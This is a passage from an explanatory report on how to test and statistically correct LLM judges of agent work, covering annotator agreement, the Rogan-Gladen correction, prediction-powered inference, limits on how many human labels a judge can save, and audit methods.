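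A poor result on planted faults is more informative than a good one. KC tested a small Qwen2.5 model on damaged English texts, and it gave the same verdict only 63% of the time when the order of the texts was swapped, which is a good reason not to use it. But a judge that finds every planted fault may still miss the faults an agent makes on its own. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught most of the planted early stops but fewer than half of the natural failures.

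Tasks with checkable answers can mislead about how well a judge will do on the real work, even when the two look similar. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, and some judges' rankings shifted by up to 14 places from one benchmark to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences within a single benchmark. Fiedler scored each judge by the share of right answers it passed minus the share of wrong answers it passed, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that passes both equally often scores 0. When Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B, it scored 0.40 in mathematics and only 0.09 in biology.

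Some real cases also get an answer later. If the double charges return after the repair, the agent's diagnosis was probably wrong, and the shop could add the report to its test set. The diagnosis could still be wrong even if the charges don't return.

### When the experts disagree

Expert labels are a useful standard only if the experts agree on what they are labelling. In Im's study, two annotators read the same airline and retail policies and decided whether the agent had complied in each of 120 episodes. They agreed on 78 (65%).

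Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one answers "yes". Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Here c was about 0.49, so kappa was 0.317.

The annotators then met to settle their criteria. They decided that an episode complied with the policy if its final state did, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it along the way. They labelled all 120 episodes again, separately, and this time agreed on 89 (74%). But kappa fell slightly:

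(0.742 − 0.628) / (1 − 0.628) = 0.306.

Under the new rule, both annotators answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from 49% to 63%. This can make kappa low even when people agree on most cases, so Im had planned to also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595, so the meeting probably helped, but the annotators still disagreed on 31 episodes under the agreed rule.

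They agreed more on the other two questions. Kappa was 0.686 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly and 0.477 on whether it was right to change the database or leave it unchanged. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 between experts before using their labels to test a judge. Only the question about the request meets that threshold.

Without a shared standard, it is hard to say what counts as a judge's error. Every episode in Im's sample has a final label, but some of those labels reflect a choice between two readings of the policy, so a judge that disagrees with the label may have read the policy as one of the experts first did. When Im used only the labels on which the annotators had agreed independently, the main results on the other two questions held, but the order of the evaluators on policy compliance changed. Im therefore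 doesn't rank them on that question.

The shop should have two engineers label the same reports before it tests the judge. If they disagree about what makes a description fair, for example, the shop needs to rewrite that criterion before testing. Im suggests breaking a policy into clauses that people can check against individual events in the record, and setting aside the clauses that remain open to interpretation.

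### Correcting a biased judge's average

Labelled cases also let a developer correct a judge's pass share, the share of all work that it passes. Suppose a share θ of the work is right, and the judge passes a share r of right work and a share w of wrong work. Its pass share is then

p = θr + (1 − θ)w,

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − w) / (r − w).

The true pass share is (observed pass share − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judges, estimating the two rates from a labelled set.

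The shop's judge passed 90% of right reports and 25% of wrong ones. If it passes 800 of 1,000 new reports, the corrected share of right reports is (0.80 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.846, or about 846 reports. The shop tested only 40 wrong reports, so the false-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. That uncertainty alone puts the corrected share between 80% and 87%.

The correction applies only to the average. It implies that about 38 of the 800 passed reports are wrong, but not which ones. Under Bayes' rule, every passed report has the same chance of being wrong unless the shop knows something more about it.

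### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by r − w, so it becomes unstable when a judge passes right and wrong work at similar rates. Im's small judge, GPT-4.1 mini without the policy, had a pass share of 0.949 in the weighted sample, a true-pass rate of 0.9683 and a false-pass rate of 0.9236:

θ = (0.949 − 0.9236) / (0.9683 − 0.9236) = 0.0254 / 0.0447 = 0.57.

This necessarily matches the annotators' figure of 56.8%, because both rates come from the same labels. But an error of one percentage point in the pass share would change the result by about 22 points. In practice, a developer would take the rates from the labelled sample and the pass share from all the work. The judge passed 95.6% of the 2,160 episodes, 0.7 points more than in the weighted sample. With that pass share, the formula gives 73% instead of 57%. For GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, r − w is 0.46, so a one-point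 error changes the result by only about 2 points.

For many judges, correcting the pass rate for the judge's known errors gives a fairly unstable estimate of how many outputs are correct. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, found that 14 judges passed more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. If a judge passes 96% of correct outputs and 75% of wrong ones, a one-point error in its measured pass rate moves the corrected estimate by almost 5 points.

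Small labelled sets can also make the corrected results inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used the formula to compare two experimental conditions, with 48 labelled examples for each. The correction cut the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2, while direct ratings by another model put it at 7.0. The uncertainty range for the corrected difference included zero, so it remained unclear which condition had the higher rate.

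In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of agents that handle transactions for real users caught about a fifth of the failure patterns that people found. If it raised no false alarms, the true failure rate would be about five times the reported one. But multiplying by five can't correct the result for one batch, in which the judge reported no failures. The factor of five is also a rough guide, because it is based on failure patterns, while the judge's verdicts covered individual turns of a conversation. Nobody had measured what share of failed turns it caught.

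A method called prediction-powered inference is less fragile. It starts with the share of the labelled sample that people passed, h, and adjusts it:

θ = h + λ(p − p′),

where p is the judge's pass share on all the work and p′ is its pass share on the labelled sample. The weight λ is chosen to minimise the uncertainty, and it shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse. For Im's small judge, the best λ is about 0.23, so the 0.7-point difference that moved the other formula's answer by 16 points moves this one by less than 0.2. With a judge this poor, the method simply relies on the human labels.

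### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed to estimate that model's average score. Even with unlimited verdicts from such a judge, 100 human labels give an estimate no more precise than 200 would alone.

If an agent gets 90% of 1,000 tasks right and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time, the judge makes 100 errors, as many as the agent whose errors it is supposed to measure.

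The general limit depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Verdicts can multiply the value of the labels by at most

τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²).

If the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so τ can't exceed 2. The proof assumes that verdicts and labels are both pass or fail, that people label a random sample, and that the estimation method is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average.

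The same formula gives limits for judges discussed earlier:

| Judge | r − w | Most that 100 labels plus unlimited verdicts can be worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy (Im) | 0.045 | 101 labels |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy (Im) | 0.46 | 127 labels |
| The shop's judge (invented figures) | 0.65 | 162 labels |

All three judges agree with the truth more often than the agent succeeds, so the proof would allow them to do better than 2, but none of them does.

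In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on multiple-choice questions and chat answers, the limit stayed below 2 except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of a plain verdict helped, but the limit still stayed below 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

A judge can save more labels if checking is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, for example, the limit on the saving rises to a factor of 4. A cleverer choice of which cases to label can also help, but adding a judge rarely gained more than a factor of 2 over labels chosen in a similar way without one.

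Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and a judge fails 10% of the agent's work at random. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time and its 90% pass rate matches the agent's accuracy, but its verdicts contain no information about which work is right.

### The AI Security Institute's framework

A single agreement figure doesn't explain why a judge and a person disagree. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present the statistical framework that UK AISI developed to separate the possible reasons. It uses generalised linear models, which predict a verdict from a weighted sum of factors. For pass or fail verdicts on the work of two agents, the simplest useful version is

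log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁G + β₂A,

where G is +1 for the judge and −1 for a person, and A is +1 for one agent and −1 for the other. The coefficient β₁ measures how lenient the judge is compared with the person, and β₂ measures how much better one agent does than the other. If β₀ is 1, β₁ is 0.5 and the agents are equally good, the judge passes 82% of the work and the person passes 62%.

Developers can add terms for other possible causes, including individual graders and questions. A term for each combination of judge and agent shows whether a judge favours its own model family, and a term for length shows whether it favours long answers. The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, which matters when there are few labels.

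In an example from Dubois and colleagues, several people and model judges scored answers to four questions. Their agreement was worse than chance, but most of the disagreement arose because the judges were consistently stricter than the people. Agreement rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues adjusted for each grader's average strictness. A developer can correct for a constant difference in strictness, but not for verdicts that vary at random.

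All the examples use simulated data, so they show how to apply the framework but not how well it works on real judges. The framework also treats the human scores as the truth. A judge with no average bias can still be wrong often. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy made false passes and false fails almost equally often, so its average bias, β₁, would be close to zero even though it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

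### Google's audit method

In October 2026, Google published a simpler, three-part method for checking judges. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, developers should:

- run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary;
- compare its verdicts with those of experts, using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement;
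- use separate judges for separate criteria, and at least two different models on the same output.

Im's results show why the comparison with experts matters. The small judge nearly always repeated its verdict, so it would have done very well on the first check, but its kappa with the annotators' labels on the task was only about 0.05. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy had a kappa of about 0.46, still below the 0.686 between the two annotators.

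Correcting for chance matters for other judges too. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers, was 33 to 41 points higher than chance-corrected agreement.

Using several models as judges can reveal cases that need a closer look. But their agreement doesn't replace expert labels, because different models make many of the same mistakes, as the models in Kohli's panel did.

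### When to repeat the test

A judge's error rates depend on whose work it grades, so the shop has to measure them on its current agent's mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that judges passed more wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them. Suppose an upgrade to the shop's agent raised the judge's false-pass rate from 25% to 70%, while the judge still passed 90% of right reports. If 80% of the new agent's reports were right, the judge would pass 86% of all reports. Correcting that figure with the old error rates would give an estimate of 94%, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected figure.

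Fiedler found this problem in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, and the 95% interval excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

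Fiedler recommends reporting r − w for each model, with its uncertainty, and drawing weaker conclusions if r − w is small or varies between models. But a correction with shared rates can mislead even when the values are similar. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and their values of r − w did not clearly differ, yet this correction still put Gemma clearly behind.

The shop therefore needs new labels when it changes the agent, but not when it changes the judge or the judge's prompt, because it can test the changed judge on reports from the current agent that engineers have already labelled. A provider can also change a model without changing its name, so the shop should repeat the test regularly even if it has changed nothing itself. At 11 cents a verdict, rerunning the judge on 200 labelled reports costs $22.
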